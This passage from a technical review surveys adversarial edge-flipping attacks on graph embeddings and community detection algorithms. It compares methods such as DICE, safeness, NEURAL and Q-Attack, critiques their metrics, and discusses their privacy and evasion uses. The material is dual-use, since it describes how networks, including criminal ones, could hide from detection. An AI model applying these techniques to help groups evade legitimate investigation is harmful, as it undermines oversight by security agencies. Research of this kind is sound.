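The attackers in both studies see the whole graph and the target pairs, but are not allowed to flip a target pair directly. Sun and colleagues search with gradient steps that adjust all the missing edges together, which can find additions that work only in combination, whereas Bojchevski and Günnemann score each flip on its own.

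The measures of success also differ. Sun and colleagues optimise summed similarities, which change with every small movement of the vectors. Bojchevski and Günnemann use average precision, which changes only when one pair overtakes another in the ranking. A single added edge may therefore move many pairs in the direction the attacker wants without changing average precision.

Their attack may also have had too few good additions to choose from. Suppose it drew its candidates from a sample of 0.5% of the missing edges, as their general attack did. The target set had about 800 true edges and 2,400 false pairs. The most useful additions for a false pair are probably those that join a neighbour of one node to a neighbour of the other, as in the indirect attack above. With an average degree of 5.7, each false pair has about 32 of these, for a total of about 77,000. The sample would contain only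 about 400 of them, fewer than half the budget of 1,000. Removals had no such limit, since nearly every existing edge was a candidate. The weakness of additions in this experiment therefore seems to come more from the search than from DeepWalk itself. Neither study tested this by running both searches on the same target pairs.

When the attacker did not know the test pairs, choosing which edges to delete gave no advantage over random deletion on link prediction. Gupta and Chakraborty reran the general attack, which optimises for the embedding's overall loss, on Cora. Deleting 1,000 chosen edges lowered DeepWalk's average precision from 0.95 to 0.93, while deleting 1,000 random ones lowered it to 0.92. LINE's average precision was 0.93 after the chosen deletions and 0.91 after the random ones. This suggests that knowledge of the test pairs accounts for much of the damage in the other two studies.

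Mara and colleagues tested network reconstruction, which measures how well a classifier can distinguish the original graph's edges from its non-edges using vectors learned from the altered graph. Deleting edges did slightly more damage than adding them, the opposite of their result for node classification. Most embedding methods still reconstructed a Facebook friendship graph almost perfectly under large random attacks. Whether additions or deletions do more harm depends on the task, because a false edge can lead a classifier to assign a paper to the wrong field while leaving the paper's real citations easy to recover.

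In *Unsupervised Euclidean Distance Attack on Network Embedding*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2019) designed an attack that did not target a particular task. They measured each node's distance to every other node in the embedding and looked for edge flips that made the new distances correlate as little as possible with the old ones. Their genetic algorithm kept a population of 20 sets of flips, combined and mutated the best, and refitted DeepWalk to score each new set. On the two smallest graphs, with 34 and 107 nodes, deleting edges disturbed the distances more than adding the same number.

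This method doesn't require a theory of DeepWalk, but it is slow. With 16 new sets in each of 1,000 generations, the search fits DeepWalk 16,000 times, which takes 11 days at a minute per fit. DeepWalk is also random, so a set of flips may score well because of one unusual run. Yu and colleagues averaged their reported results over 100 repetitions, which reduces this noise in the evaluation but not in the search.

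### What the chosen edges look like

To see which edges their availability attack tended to add, Sun and colleagues built a co-author network of 1,000 researchers, half from machine learning and data mining and half from computer security. Only 3.6% of the existing links crossed between the fields, compared with 39 of the first 40 edges that the attack added.

The comparison with 3.6% exaggerates how unusual this is. Slightly over half of all the missing links cross between the fields, so a random attack would have added about 21 crossing edges out of 40, but 39 is still far more than chance would give. In an integrity attack on the same network, five deletions elsewhere in the graph cut the similarity of two Stanford professors, one from each field, from 0.67 to 0.37. The two most important deletions were on the shortest path between the professors.

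Yu and colleagues found the same tendency, although they gave their algorithm no information about communities. Most of the edges it added connected different communities, and most of the edges it deleted were within one. An embedding places members of a community close together, so adding or deleting an edge disturbs distances most when it blurs the boundaries between communities.

Bojchevski and Günnemann found that the 1,000 edges their attack ranked highest on Cora joined nodes of low, medium and high degree. The centrality of these edges, a measure of how important an edge is to the network, was distributed much like that of other edges. Gupta and Chakraborty reported the same for their attack on both Cora and Citeseer, although that attack deliberately makes neighbours less alike. Harmful edges differ from others in which groups they join, which neither degree nor centrality measures.

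A defender who knows the groups could therefore inspect the edges between them, but the real edges would greatly outnumber the false ones. In the co-author network, removing every edge between groups after the attack would delete 39 false edges and 1,014 real ones. Those real edges are also the most informative about who might collaborate across fields.

The pattern depends on similar nodes being linked. Mara and colleagues tested a university database whose edges join students to courses and courses to study programmes, but never two nodes of the same type. They applied the DICE heuristic with each type of node as a group. The groups had no internal edges to delete, so DICE only added edges between groups, which reinforced the existing structure, and node2vec's errors in classifying the nodes fell as the budget grew. But the same attack raised the errors on a network of company partnerships,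 in which 70.9% of edges join companies in the same line of business.

### Transfer to other embedding methods

An attacker rarely knows which embedding the owner uses. Bojchevski and Günnemann removed the edges whose loss they estimated would damage DeepWalk most, then fitted several other models to the altered graph. Spectral embedding takes its vectors from eigenvectors of the graph, label propagation spreads known labels along the edges, and a graph convolutional network (GCN) is a common type of graph neural network. The table shows the change in F1, in percent, after these removals and after the strongest baseline, which removes edges with high centrality.

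| Removed edges | DeepWalk | node2vec | Spectral embedding | Label propagation | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 250 chosen | −3.97 | −2.04 | −2.11 | −5.78 | −3.34 |
| Cora, 250 central | −0.65 | −0.57 | −0.86 | −1.23 | −6.33 |
| Cora, 500 chosen | −4.71 | −3.48 | −4.57 | −8.95 | −2.33 |
| Cora, 500 central | −1.22 | −0.64 | −0.51 | −2.69 | −0.64 |
| Citeseer, 500 chosen | −11.47 | −10.24 | −4.57 | −6.27 | −8.61 |
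| Citeseer, 500 central | −2.33 | −1.01 | +0.38 | −3.15 | −1.40 |

The attack did more damage than the baseline in every cell of the table but one. With 250 edges removed from Cora, the baseline lowered the GCN's performance by 6.33%, nearly twice as much as the attack did. Doubling the baseline's budget reduced the drop to 0.64%, which makes little sense, so the figure is probably noise or a misprint. The attack's effect on the GCN also shrank when its budget doubled. The table is therefore weak evidence that the attack transfers at all to this model on Cora. The evidence is better for node2vec, where the drop grew with the budget on both graphs and was always larger than the baseline's.

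Sun and colleagues tested transfer in link prediction with 100, 200 and 300 flips. Flips computed against DeepWalk transferred better than those computed against LINE, and additions transferred better than deletions. The most resistant model was a variational graph autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce the graph's edges from node vectors. They tested it only with flips computed against other models, so it might be less resistant to flips optimised against it.

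Yu and colleagues reported that attacks designed against DeepWalk also worked well against other methods. They altered 6% of the links in a network of 107 *Game of Thrones* characters and fitted HOPE, an embedding that factorises a matrix of node similarities. The classifier's micro-F1 fell from 0.913 to 0.837 under the attack and to 0.854 under random changes. They also tested a community detection algorithm in which each node repeatedly adopts the most common label among its neighbours. Its agreement with the true groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.672 to 0.497 under the attack and to 0.565 under random changes. The attack did more damage than random changes in both cases, but random changes alone produced more than half of each fall.

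The 2026 experiments in *IGA-LWP* also passed altered graphs to a GCN, and the attack on edge weights again caused larger errors than either simpler method. In all these tests, the attacker saw the full graph and lacked only the knowledge of which model the owner had chosen.

### Embeddings from contrastive learning

Contrastive learning has replaced random walks in much of the research on learning from graphs without labels. Many of these methods also use information about each node, such as the words in a paper. Zhang and colleagues attacked one called GCA. It makes two views of the graph by randomly dropping edges and masking parts of the node features, and passes both through a GCN. If a and b are a node's vectors in the two views, its loss is

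−log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / (exp(s(a, b)/τ) + Σ exp(s(a, c)/τ)) ],

where s is a similarity such as the cosine, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the vectors c of all other nodes in both views. The loss is low when a node's two vectors are close together and far from everyone else's.

The attacker trains GCA and then computes how the loss changes with each entry of the two views' adjacency matrices. An edge that random dropping has deleted from only one view gets large gradients of opposite sign in the two views, only because the views differ. Zhang and colleagues add the two gradients so that they cancel, then sum the results over several random pairs of views. Among the edges whose flip should raise the loss, they flip the one with the largest total gradient, then retrain the model and repeat. Flipping 10% of Cora's edges takes 527 rounds of training. The full method also stores a gradient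 for every pair of nodes, so it does not suit large graphs.

With 10% of the edges flipped on Cora, a classifier using GCA's vectors was 68.1% accurate, compared with 76.7% after Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack with the same budget. The older attack evidently had almost no effect here, since accuracy was slightly lower, at 74.9%, when it flipped only 1% of the edges. On Citeseer, the two attacks left accuracies of 53.7% and 66.1%, respectively. Metattack, which uses labels and was built to damage GCN classifiers, lowered accuracy further, to 61.7% on Cora and 29.5% on Citeseer.

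Labels gave attackers less of an advantage in link prediction. Zhang and colleagues measured it by AUC, the chance that a true edge ranks above a false pair. On Cora at the 10% budget, the AUC was 0.842 after their attack, 0.850 after Metattack and 0.910 after the older attack. The AUC fell much less than in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues' attack, unlike Sun's, did not optimise against the test pairs.

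Zhang and colleagues credit contrastive training for GCA's resistance to the older attack, since a model that sees many randomly thinned versions of a graph learns not to depend on any one edge. Their results on PolBlogs suggest that node features matter as well. The blogs have no features, so the researchers gave each one random numbers, which left GCA with no useful text to use. At 10%, the older attack, designed for random walks, lowered accuracy to 78.9%, close to the 77.3% left by the new attack, which was designed for GCA.

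The transfer works better in the other direction. When Zhang and colleagues fitted DeepWalk to graphs they had poisoned to harm GCA, classification accuracy on Cora at the 10% budget was 63.8%, compared with 62.8% under the attack designed for DeepWalk. In link prediction, the attack designed for GCA harmed DeepWalk more than the one designed for DeepWalk, with an AUC of 0.839 compared with 0.881.

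*VGFL-SA* (2025) applies the same idea to vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different data about the same nodes and train a model together without pooling their data. The attacker controls some of these participants and sees their edges and node features, but no labels. The attack creates two views of this data by altering edges according to node degree and shuffling features, then flips the edges with the largest gradients of a contrastive loss. It did more damage than other attacks that don't use labels, and in some cases more than attacks that do. This setting is more realistic than most benchmarks because the attacker changes only the part of the graph held by the participants it controls.

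Guo and colleagues also tested newer methods under random edge deletion. With half the edges deleted, DeepWalk's average accuracy was 50.2%. BGRL, which trains one network to predict another's output for a different view of the graph, still reached 71.7%. GraphMAE, which hides node features and learns to reconstruct them, reached 72.8%. Both use the text attached to each node, which DeepWalk does not use and which remains when edges are deleted. Guo and colleagues exclude adaptive attacks, so the comparison shows only how well these methods tolerate missing data. GCA also tolerated edge changes chosen to harm DeepWalk, but it lost accuracy when Zhang and colleagues chose flips to increase GCA's own loss.

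### Defences and adaptive attackers

The early attack papers tested no defences for DeepWalk, LINE or node2vec. Mara and colleagues found that two factorisation methods withstood added edges slightly better than the other embeddings, but their attacks were simple rules that took no account of the embedding. One of the two methods, NetMF, is Qiu and colleagues' direct factorisation of DeepWalk's matrix. Bojchevski and Günnemann derived their attack from the same matrix, so an attacker who expects NetMF already has a method suited to it.

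Most defences for contrastive embeddings rely on adversarial training, in which the model learns from both random views and views altered to be as difficult as possible. *Why Node-wise Gates Fail Without Labels* (2026) lists three earlier methods of this kind, AD-GCL, RDGI and ARIEL. It also offers an optional extension that alters edges and features and measures how sensitive each channel of the model's representation is to the changes. *Self-Supervised Graph Learning via Spectral Bootstrapping and Laplacian-Based Augmentations* (2025) combines adversarial training with a teacher network and a student network, and reports greater robustness to several types of attack.

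Such a result is stronger evidence if the attacker computed the flips against the defended model. Adversarial training prepares a model for the alterations its own training procedure can generate. A test that reuses poisoned graphs made for an undefended GCN measures resistance to transferred attacks. GCA passed a test of this kind and later failed a harder one.

Lin and colleagues similarly argue that new attacks may keep defeating new defences for graph neural networks. Their method smooths the vectors by deleting random edges, and it also deletes random edges during training. When added to GRACE, an existing contrastive method, it performed better than rival defences against several attacks on the graph's structure. The attacker in their threat model has a clean encoder and the data used to train the downstream classifier, but does not know the encoder's architecture. The experiments therefore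 provide little evidence of how well the method works against an attacker who plans around the random deletions. The method's certificate covers such an attacker, but only for evasion.

The harder test for poisoning could follow Zhang and colleagues' procedure. The attacker would run it on the defended model, retraining that model with its defences after every edge flip. A defence that makes training ten times slower would make this attack about ten times slower too, but the attacker can save time by flipping several edges per round or stopping each training run early. Zhang and colleagues mention both shortcuts and expect them to weaken the attack somewhat.

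## Experiments that hide or break up communities

Experiments on community detection test attacks that hide one group and attacks that disrupt the division of the whole graph into communities. An attack can do one without the other, because hiding a small group hardly changes the rest of a large division, and a badly disrupted division can still contain one group intact.

### Cutting links inside the group and adding links outside

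DICE stands for "disconnect internally, connect externally". A group with a budget of b flips deletes d links between its own members and adds b − d links from members to outsiders. The group needs to know only who its members are. On Facebook, as Waniek and colleagues point out, members could unfriend some of one another and send friend requests to classmates, neighbours or strangers. Choosing d involves a trade-off, because deleting a link removes a real tie that existed for a reason, while adding one creates a fake tie and requires an outsider's consent.

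Waniek and colleagues measure success with a concealment score that has two parts. Let k be the number of communities that the algorithm returns, s the number that contain at least one member of the group, and t the largest number of members in any one community. The first part measures how widely the members are spread:

(s − 1) / ((k − 1) × t).

The second part is the share of all outsiders who are in a community with at least one member. In the experiments, the score is the average of the two parts. (The printed formula for the second part sums over every community, which would always give 1, but the accompanying explanation counts only communities that contain members.)

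Suppose the aim is to hide nodes 1, 2 and 3 of the two-triangle graph. If the algorithm returns the two triangles, the score is 0. If both edges joining node 3 to nodes 1 and 2 are deleted, the best division puts node 3 with nodes 4, 5 and 6. The first part of the score is then 1/(1 × 2), or 0.5. The second part is 1, because all three outsiders share a community with node 3, so the score is 0.75. This overstates how well the group is hidden, since nodes 1 and 2 now form a community of their own with no outsiders in it.

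In 2016 Waniek and colleagues tested DICE against seven detection algorithms on the networks behind the 9/11, Bali and Madrid attacks, on fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and on randomly generated graphs. For each algorithm, the group to hide was the median-sized community it had found, so the group started out fully exposed. The group then applied DICE in rounds, choosing links at random, until it had made about one flip per member. The results varied with the algorithm but depended little on d. Infomap, which looks for the division that gives the shortest description of a random walk on the graph, was the hardest to fool.

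Some of this resistance may come from how the score is calculated. Suppose five members end up in five different communities of equal size. If the algorithm returns only those five communities, the score is 1. If it returns 50, the first part of the score is 4/49, the second is about 0.1, and the score is 0.09, although the members are just as scattered. The score therefore makes any algorithm that returns many small communities seem hard to fool.

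### Hiding a group that stays connected

Random deletions can cut members off from one another. Fionda and Pirrò tried to prevent this with a measure called safeness. Let c be the number of members in the group. If a member has i links to other members and o links to outsiders, and can reach r other members through the group, its safeness is

½ × (r − i)/(c − 1) + ½ × o/(i + o).

A member is safest if a single link connects it to the rest of the group and all its other links lead outside. The group's safeness is the average of its members' safeness. At each step, the algorithm compares the best link to delete inside the group with the best link to add, which runs from the member with the smallest share of outside links to a random outsider. It makes whichever change raises the group's safeness more, and it needs no information about links between outsiders.

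Deleting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 raises the safeness of the triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3 by 0.17, because nodes 1 and 2 can still reach each other through node 3. Adding an edge from node 1 to node 6 raises it by 0.06. After either change, the two triangles are still the division with the highest modularity, so a rise in safeness, like a fall in modularity, doesn't guarantee that a community is hidden.

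Fionda and Pirrò judge the outcome with a different measure, the deception score. Let p be the number of disconnected pieces the group has fallen into and a the average share of group members in the communities that contain any. The score is

(1 − (p − 1)/(c − 1)) × ½ × ((s − 1)/c + 1 − a).

The deception score is 0 if the algorithm returns the group exactly, and approaches 1 if the algorithm puts each member of a large, connected group in a different large community. When node 3 loses its links to nodes 1 and 2 and joins the other triangle, the score is 0.18. It would be 0.35 if the group had stayed connected.

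In one example, Louvain found a six-person community in a karate club of 34 people. Edge flips chosen to lower modularity raised the group's deception score from 0 to 0.307 but cut one member off from the other five. Flips chosen for safeness raised the score to 0.436 and left the six members split evenly between two communities, with all of them still able to reach one another.

The full tests in 2016 covered seven real networks, nine detection algorithms and budgets of one to four flips. Safeness generally did better than modularity, and only its deception scores always rose with the budget. But the comparison favours safeness, because the deception score rewards connectivity, which only the safeness algorithm protects. Groups that were smaller relative to the network were easier to hide. The highest scores came from a US power grid with 4,941 nodes, where one flip was enough to deceive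 label propagation, the algorithm in which nodes copy their neighbours' most common label.

### NEURAL and the random baseline

Mittal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2021), in *Hide and Seek*, replaced safeness with permanence, a measure of how firmly a node belongs to its community. Let i be the node's number of links inside its community, e the largest number of links it has to any one other community, and g the share of its neighbours inside the community that are linked to each other. For a node of degree k, permanence is

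i/(e × k) − (1 − g).

Node 3 in the two-triangle graph has i = 2, e = 1, k = 3 and g = 1, so its permanence is 0.67. Adding a second link from node 3 to the other triangle lowers this to 0.25. Deleting the edge between its neighbours, nodes 1 and 2, in the original graph lowers it to −0.33.

The NEURAL algorithm repeatedly makes the link change that most lowers permanence, which is always deleting a link inside the group or adding one to another community. Its running time is proportional to the number of nodes and links in the group. Unlike the safeness algorithm, it needs to know which communities the members' outside contacts belong to.

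Mittal and colleagues compared NEURAL with DICE, safeness and random flips on seven graphs, with a budget of flips equal to 30% of the group's size. A group of 50 would get 15 flips, compared with about 50 in the tests of DICE. One of their measures is the number of communities that contain members of the group after the attack. The table gives the average of this number when Louvain detects the communities.

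| Graph | Random flips | DICE | Safeness | NEURAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club, 34 nodes | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Dolphins, 62 nodes | 1.40 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| Word pairs, 112 nodes | 2.86 | 3.23 | 3.86 | 4.14 |
| Power grid, 4,941 nodes | 1.10 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| DBLP, 317,080 nodes | 3.50 | 4.25 | 5.00 | 5.33 |

In the random column, random flips on DBLP left the average group spread over 3.5 communities. A few flips among a million edges could hardly cause that much scatter, so most of it probably comes from Louvain, which can give different results on nearly identical graphs. NEURAL raised that average by less than two. The measure also counts communities that contain only one member of the group, so a group of 1,000 would score 5 if 996 members stayed together and the other four each landed in a different community.

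NEURAL's composite score over all graphs and measures was 5.53 out of 6, which is 27% above safeness and 129% above DICE. This score exaggerates the differences because the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0 for each measure and detection algorithm, however close they are. One measure, normalised mutual information (NMI), is 1 if two divisions are identical and 0 if one gives no information about the other. For Louvain on DBLP, NMI between the divisions before and after the attack ranged only from 0.97 to 1.00 across all the methods.

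NMI over the whole graph is not sensitive enough to show how well a group is hidden, so Mittal and colleagues also calculated it for just the group and its immediate neighbours. On synthetic graphs of 10,000 nodes, the overall NMI was 0.98 after NEURAL and 0.99 after random flips, while the local NMI was 0.26 after NEURAL and 0.97 after random flips. On these graphs, hiding improved as the budget rose from 10% to 60% of the group's size, and groups with more outside links were easier to hide.

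In a network of 3,616 terrorist organisations, where links join those with similar attacks, NEURAL tended to delete links between the most similar organisations first. In a social network, it might likewise require people to sacrifice their closest ties.

### Hiding one person's membership

A single user may want to stop a platform from placing them in, say, a religious community, without hiding the community itself. In *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search*, Bernini, Silvestri and Tolomei (2024) look for a small change to the user's links that would alter the algorithm's answer. The result is advice such as "if you unfollow these two people, the algorithm will no longer place you in this community".

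They define success by comparing the user's old and new communities, leaving out the user. The similarity is twice the number of people who are in both communities, divided by the sum of the two communities' sizes. In the main tests, a user counts as hidden if the similarity is at most 0.5. A user can therefore count as hidden while still grouped with everyone from the old community. For example, if the old community had ten other people and all ten are among the 30 others in the new one, the similarity is 2 × 10/(10 + 30) = 0.5.

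A reinforcement learning agent chooses the changes. At each step it deletes one of the user's links inside the community or adds one outside, and then the detection algorithm runs again. The agent receives a reward for success and a penalty for altering the graph or other people's communities. Bernini and colleagues trained the agent on the network of word pairs, using a detection algorithm that merges communities greedily to raise modularity. They then tested it on five graphs, and with two detection algorithms not used in training, Louvain and Walktrap. Walktrap groups nodes using short random walks.

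The table gives the percentage of users hidden by the agent and by random flips at the largest budget, which equals the average number of links per node.

| Graph | Budget | Greedy: agent / random | Louvain: agent / random | Walktrap: agent / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 4.6 | 70.3 / 46.6 | 66.6 / 46.6 | 88.3 / 61.0 |
| Word pairs | 7.6 | 88.3 / 71.0 | 84.0 / 61.6 | 76.7 / 66.3 |
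| Wikipedia votes | 6.5 | 65.3 / 47.0 | 45.0 / 35.6 | 66.7 / 51.3 |
| Power grid | 2.7 | 91.6 / 47.3 | 82.3 / 55.3 | 62.0 / 46.0 |
| Facebook | 68 | 45.0 / 36.3 | 66.3 / 63.6 | 36.0 / 33.7 |

The agent did better than random flips everywhere, but on the Facebook graph, the largest of the five, its lead with Louvain and Walktrap was within the margin of error. With Louvain, random changes to 68 of a user's links hid the user almost two-thirds of the time. With about 34 flips, the agent hid 56.0% of users and random flips hid 48.6%.

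Bernini and colleagues say their agent wins in all but one case on the algorithm it was trained with and dominates on the other two, Louvain and Walktrap. Their results on the power grid network contradict the second claim. With Louvain and the largest budget, a simple rule based on betweenness, the number of shortest paths through a node, hid 96.0% of nodes. With Walktrap and the smallest budget, ROAM, a rule that Waniek and colleagues devised to make an individual look less central, hid 65.3%, while the agent hid 49.7%.

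The success rate also rises when success is defined more loosely. On the word pairs, with the middle budget and the greedy algorithm, the agent succeeded 61.7% of the time when the similarity had to fall to 0.3, 71.7% for 0.5 and 90.0% for 0.8. At 0.8, a user's new community may still contain most of the members of the old one.

The method requires the whole graph and the ability to run the detection algorithm on altered versions of it. Bernini and colleagues suggest that a user without this access could collect the nearby part of the graph from public profiles and then check whether advertisements aimed at the community stop, but they did not test this. Several users hiding at once could also undo one another's changes, especially if they share many contacts.

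### A genetic search for the worst division

Attacks on the whole division can change edges anywhere in the graph. In *GA Based Q-Attack on Community Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one that studied malware clustering, used a genetic algorithm to search for the most damaging combination of rewirings. Each rewiring deletes one of a node's edges and gives the same node a new one. Each candidate is a list of rewirings, and its fitness is e^(−Q), where Q is the modularity of the division that the detection algorithm returns on the altered graph.

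The search starts with 100 random candidates and runs for 500 generations. In each generation, it selects parents with probability proportional to fitness, swaps the tails of their lists at a random point, and occasionally replaces a deletion, an addition or a whole rewiring. The best 10% of the parents then replace the worst 10% of the offspring, so good attacks survive.

Q-Attack reruns the detection algorithm on each altered graph, so it avoids the error of holding the old division fixed. However, each attack requires about 50,000 detection runs, which would take five weeks if each run took a minute.

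The budget was 5% of the links for the karate club (4 rewirings) and the dolphins (8), and 2% for networks of 115 football teams (12) and 105 political books (9). Each rewiring is two flips, so the budgets are twice as large when counted in flips, as they are elsewhere. The table shows the percentage by which modularity and NMI fell. NMI here compares the detected communities with the known groups, such as the two factions into which the karate club split.

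| Detection algorithm | Karate Q | Karate NMI | Dolphins Q | Dolphins NMI | Football Q | Football NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 41.1 | 26.0 | 45.3 | 20.4 | 27.1 |
| Spectral | 37.7 | 53.8 | 44.5 | 62.8 | 20.0 | 34.2 |
| Louvain | 26.9 | 41.3 | 24.4 | 35.2 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Label propagation | 37.0 | 35.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Infomap | 74.3 | 68.1 | 12.8 | 16.0 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
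| node2vec with k-means | 43.7 | 63.9 | 19.6 | 39.9 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Average | 40.5 | 50.6 | 25.0 | 34.3 | 11.4 | 14.5 |
| Average, random rewiring | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.7 | 10.7 | 1.2 | −1.1 |

On average, the chosen rewirings did far more harm than random ones. The harm was smaller on the football network. There, the budget was a smaller share of the links, and the communities are conferences whose teams mostly play one another.

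The same study tested two simpler attacks. One rewires randomly chosen nodes, cutting a link inside their community and adding one outside. The other does the same to the nodes with the highest degree. On the karate club network, the high-degree attack lowered modularity more than the random one (14.2% against 10.4%) but lowered accuracy, measured by NMI, less (14.7% against 22.3%). Chen and colleagues suggest that well-connected nodes matter a great deal to the network's structure but are so central to their communities that they are hard to assign to the wrong one.

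Chen and colleagues also ran each poisoned graph through the algorithms it did not target. Poisoning designed for Louvain lowered the other algorithms' modularity by an average of 20.9% on the karate club but only 2.8% on the football network. That was about the same as the 2.7% from the simple attack on random nodes, which needs no genetic search. Some transferred attacks increased modularity. For example, the football graph poisoned to harm Infomap raised the spectral method's modularity by 9.7%. The evidence for transfer comes mainly from the two smallest graphs and covers only modularity, because the researchers did not report NMI for this test.

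REM, a 2019 method by Liu and colleagues, also tries to hide every community at once. It minimises an entropy, a measure of information calculated from the network and its communities. Mittal and colleagues left REM out of their comparison because this calculation requires the communities of the entire network, and because REM does not aim to hide one particular group.

### Changing the division without changing any node's degree

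Q-Attack rewards low modularity, but Fang and colleagues showed in 2025 that damaging the division into communities can also raise modularity. They built a graph of five cliques with 100, 50, 25, 15 and 10 nodes, joined in a chain by single links. They merged or split cliques and compared the old and new communities using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions.

| Change | Modularity | Adjusted Rand index |
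|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 1 |
| Merge the two largest cliques | 0.075 | 0.512 |
| Split the largest clique | 0.728 | 0.688 |
| Merge the two smallest cliques | 0.430 | 0.983 |
| Split the smallest clique | 0.401 | 0.983 |

Splitting the largest clique disrupted the division considerably and raised modularity by 80%. That clique held about three quarters of all edge ends, so the modularity formula subtracted a large share of its edges as expected by chance, and splitting the clique reduced this subtraction. The last two changes were equally disruptive but moved modularity in opposite directions.

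No attacker could make most of these changes. Merging the two largest cliques into one adds almost 5,000 links to a graph that has about 6,600. The table therefore does not show how often modularity and damage diverge under a small budget. Fang and colleagues' own attack provides more relevant evidence. As its search found better attacks on real graphs, modularity fluctuated instead of falling steadily.

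The UCD attack maximises both the fall in the adjusted Rand index and the unused part of a budget of 20% of the links. It keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both counts. A single search thus produces attacks ranging from a few flips to many, whereas Q-Attack needs a new search for each budget.

Fang and colleagues also argue that a fixed budget does not make an attack unnoticeable. Deleting a node's only link takes one flip but leaves the node isolated, which a defender can easily spot. UCD therefore makes changes in sets of four flips that keep every node's degree unchanged. For nodes a, c, d and e, it deletes the links between a and c and between d and e, then adds links between c and d and between a and e.

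In the two-triangle graph, one such set deletes the edges 1–2 and 5–6 and adds 1–5 and 2–6. Every node keeps its degree. Dividing the graph into the original triangles now gives a modularity of only 0.07, while separating nodes 1 and 5 from the other four gives 0.12, so an optimiser would no longer return the triangles. But a defender could detect the change by counting triangles, since none remain, or by comparing the graph with an earlier copy. Preserving degrees prevents detection by degree checks, but the attack is harder to carry out because the links to delete and add involve four people who may have nothing to do with the attacker.

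The tests ran Louvain, label propagation and a greedy modularity algorithm on the karate club, the dolphins and a network of 379 scientists. Fang and colleagues summarise each menu of attacks by the area under its trade-off curve, which equals the average damage of the best attack over all budgets up to the limit. For Louvain, the area was 0.54 on the karate club, 0.56 on the dolphins and 0.44 on the scientists, where the adjusted Rand index therefore fell from 1 to about 0.56 on average. For label propagation, the areas were 0.82, 0.85 and 0.67. Some of that damage may not come from the flips, because label propagation is random and a search through thousands of altered graphs will favour those on which the algorithm happened to give an unusual result.

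Two variants tend to cut links inside communities, add links between them, and pair high-degree nodes with low-degree ones. They raised the area by at most about 1%, and not in every case. UCD matched or outperformed Q-Attack, even though Q-Attack was allowed to change node degrees.

### The same result under different scores

Nearly every study introduces its own score, and the scores can rank the same results differently. The table shows four of these scores for the triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3, assuming the group stays connected.

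| Communities returned | Concealment | Deception | Communities with members | 1 − adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.68 |
| All six nodes together | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1, 4 and 2, 5 and 3, 6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 3 | 1.36 |

If all six nodes end up together, the adjusted Rand index shows a complete loss of information, but the number of communities with members does not change. In this case, the similarity measure of Bernini and colleagues for node 3 alone is 0.57, so the node does not count as hidden. In the second row, the measure is 0 and node 3 counts as hidden.

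The conflict reflects a choice about what hiding means. A group that merges whole into a larger community is safe from an investigator who looks only at the list of communities, but it may reappear if the investigator divides each community again. A scattered group is safer from this second division but may find it harder to work together, which is why Fionda and Pirrò reward connectivity.

### Which algorithms resist?

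No detection algorithm withstood attack in every study. DICE was least effective against Infomap, and Q-Attack barely affected Infomap on the football network, but on the karate club Infomap lost more modularity than any other algorithm. It may have merged most of the club into one community in some runs, which would bring modularity close to 0. In the 2021 tests of NEURAL, the average karate club group ended up in 1.34 communities with Infomap and 2.25 with Louvain, but on the dolphins network the figures were 3.80 and 2.75. Label propagation was easy to disrupt in several tests, although Q-Attack reduced its NMI on the dolphins by only 6.7%. All of these algorithms work from edges alone or from node2vec vectors, unlike the graph neural networks that CD-ATTACK targets.

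Larger budgets generally help, and larger groups need more flips. But the studies set budgets by different rules: up to four flips in total, about one or 0.3 per member, the average number of links per node, or a share of all links in the graph. A fixed budget favours small groups because it gives them more flips per member. A study could settle how difficulty grows with group size by holding the number of flips per member constant and measuring how much further a group scatters than it would in a repeated run on the unaltered graph.

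Methods that hide one group need far less information than those that disrupt the whole community division. DICE requires a list of members, and the safeness algorithm also needs their links. NEURAL must also know which communities their contacts belong to. Q-Attack and UCD need the whole graph and thousands of test runs, and may need to change links between people who are not involved. They are therefore more useful for measuring how fragile an algorithm is than for modeling what outsiders could do to a large platform. The evidence that a group could hide itself is stronger because its members control their own links, but it is limited because the experiments did not test whether strangers would accept their friend requests.

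### Privacy and evasion

Researchers mostly present community hiding as a way to protect people. Waniek and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred Facebook users' private attributes from the network's structure and other users' attributes. They argue that legal protection is unlikely in countries whose governments police social networks, so activists there need methods they can apply themselves. Fionda and Pirrò cite Laplace's Demon, software a pro-Kremlin group developed to monitor protests. Bernini and colleagues also mention journalists, and users who belong to political or religious organisations but do not want to leave a platform.

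A criminal network can use the same flips to hide. Waniek and colleagues tested DICE on terrorist networks partly to help security agencies understand how such groups could escape detection. They conclude that, instead of relying on general tools that analyse only who is linked to whom, investigators should use specialised ones that also analyse the kinds of people and relationships involved. Such tools would make evasion harder for criminals, but they would also expose activists.

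Bernini and colleagues propose that platforms offer hiding as a service, since they already have the full graph. But a willing platform could leave the user out of its community data without asking them to drop any friends. Changing links makes more sense against a platform that offers no such choice, or against an outsider who has copied the graph. In those cases, the user usually lacks the full graph that the method requires, and a platform that keeps old records can still run the algorithm on the user's original links.

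## Experiments on neural community detectors

Louvain, Infomap and label propagation group nodes by their links alone. A graph neural network can also use node attributes, such as a payment company's data on its users or the researchers' topics in a co-author database. Cutting links may therefore not be enough to hide a group, because similar attributes can still give its members similar vectors. Adding or removing a link also changes which nodes' attributes the network mixes.

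### Normalised cut as a training objective

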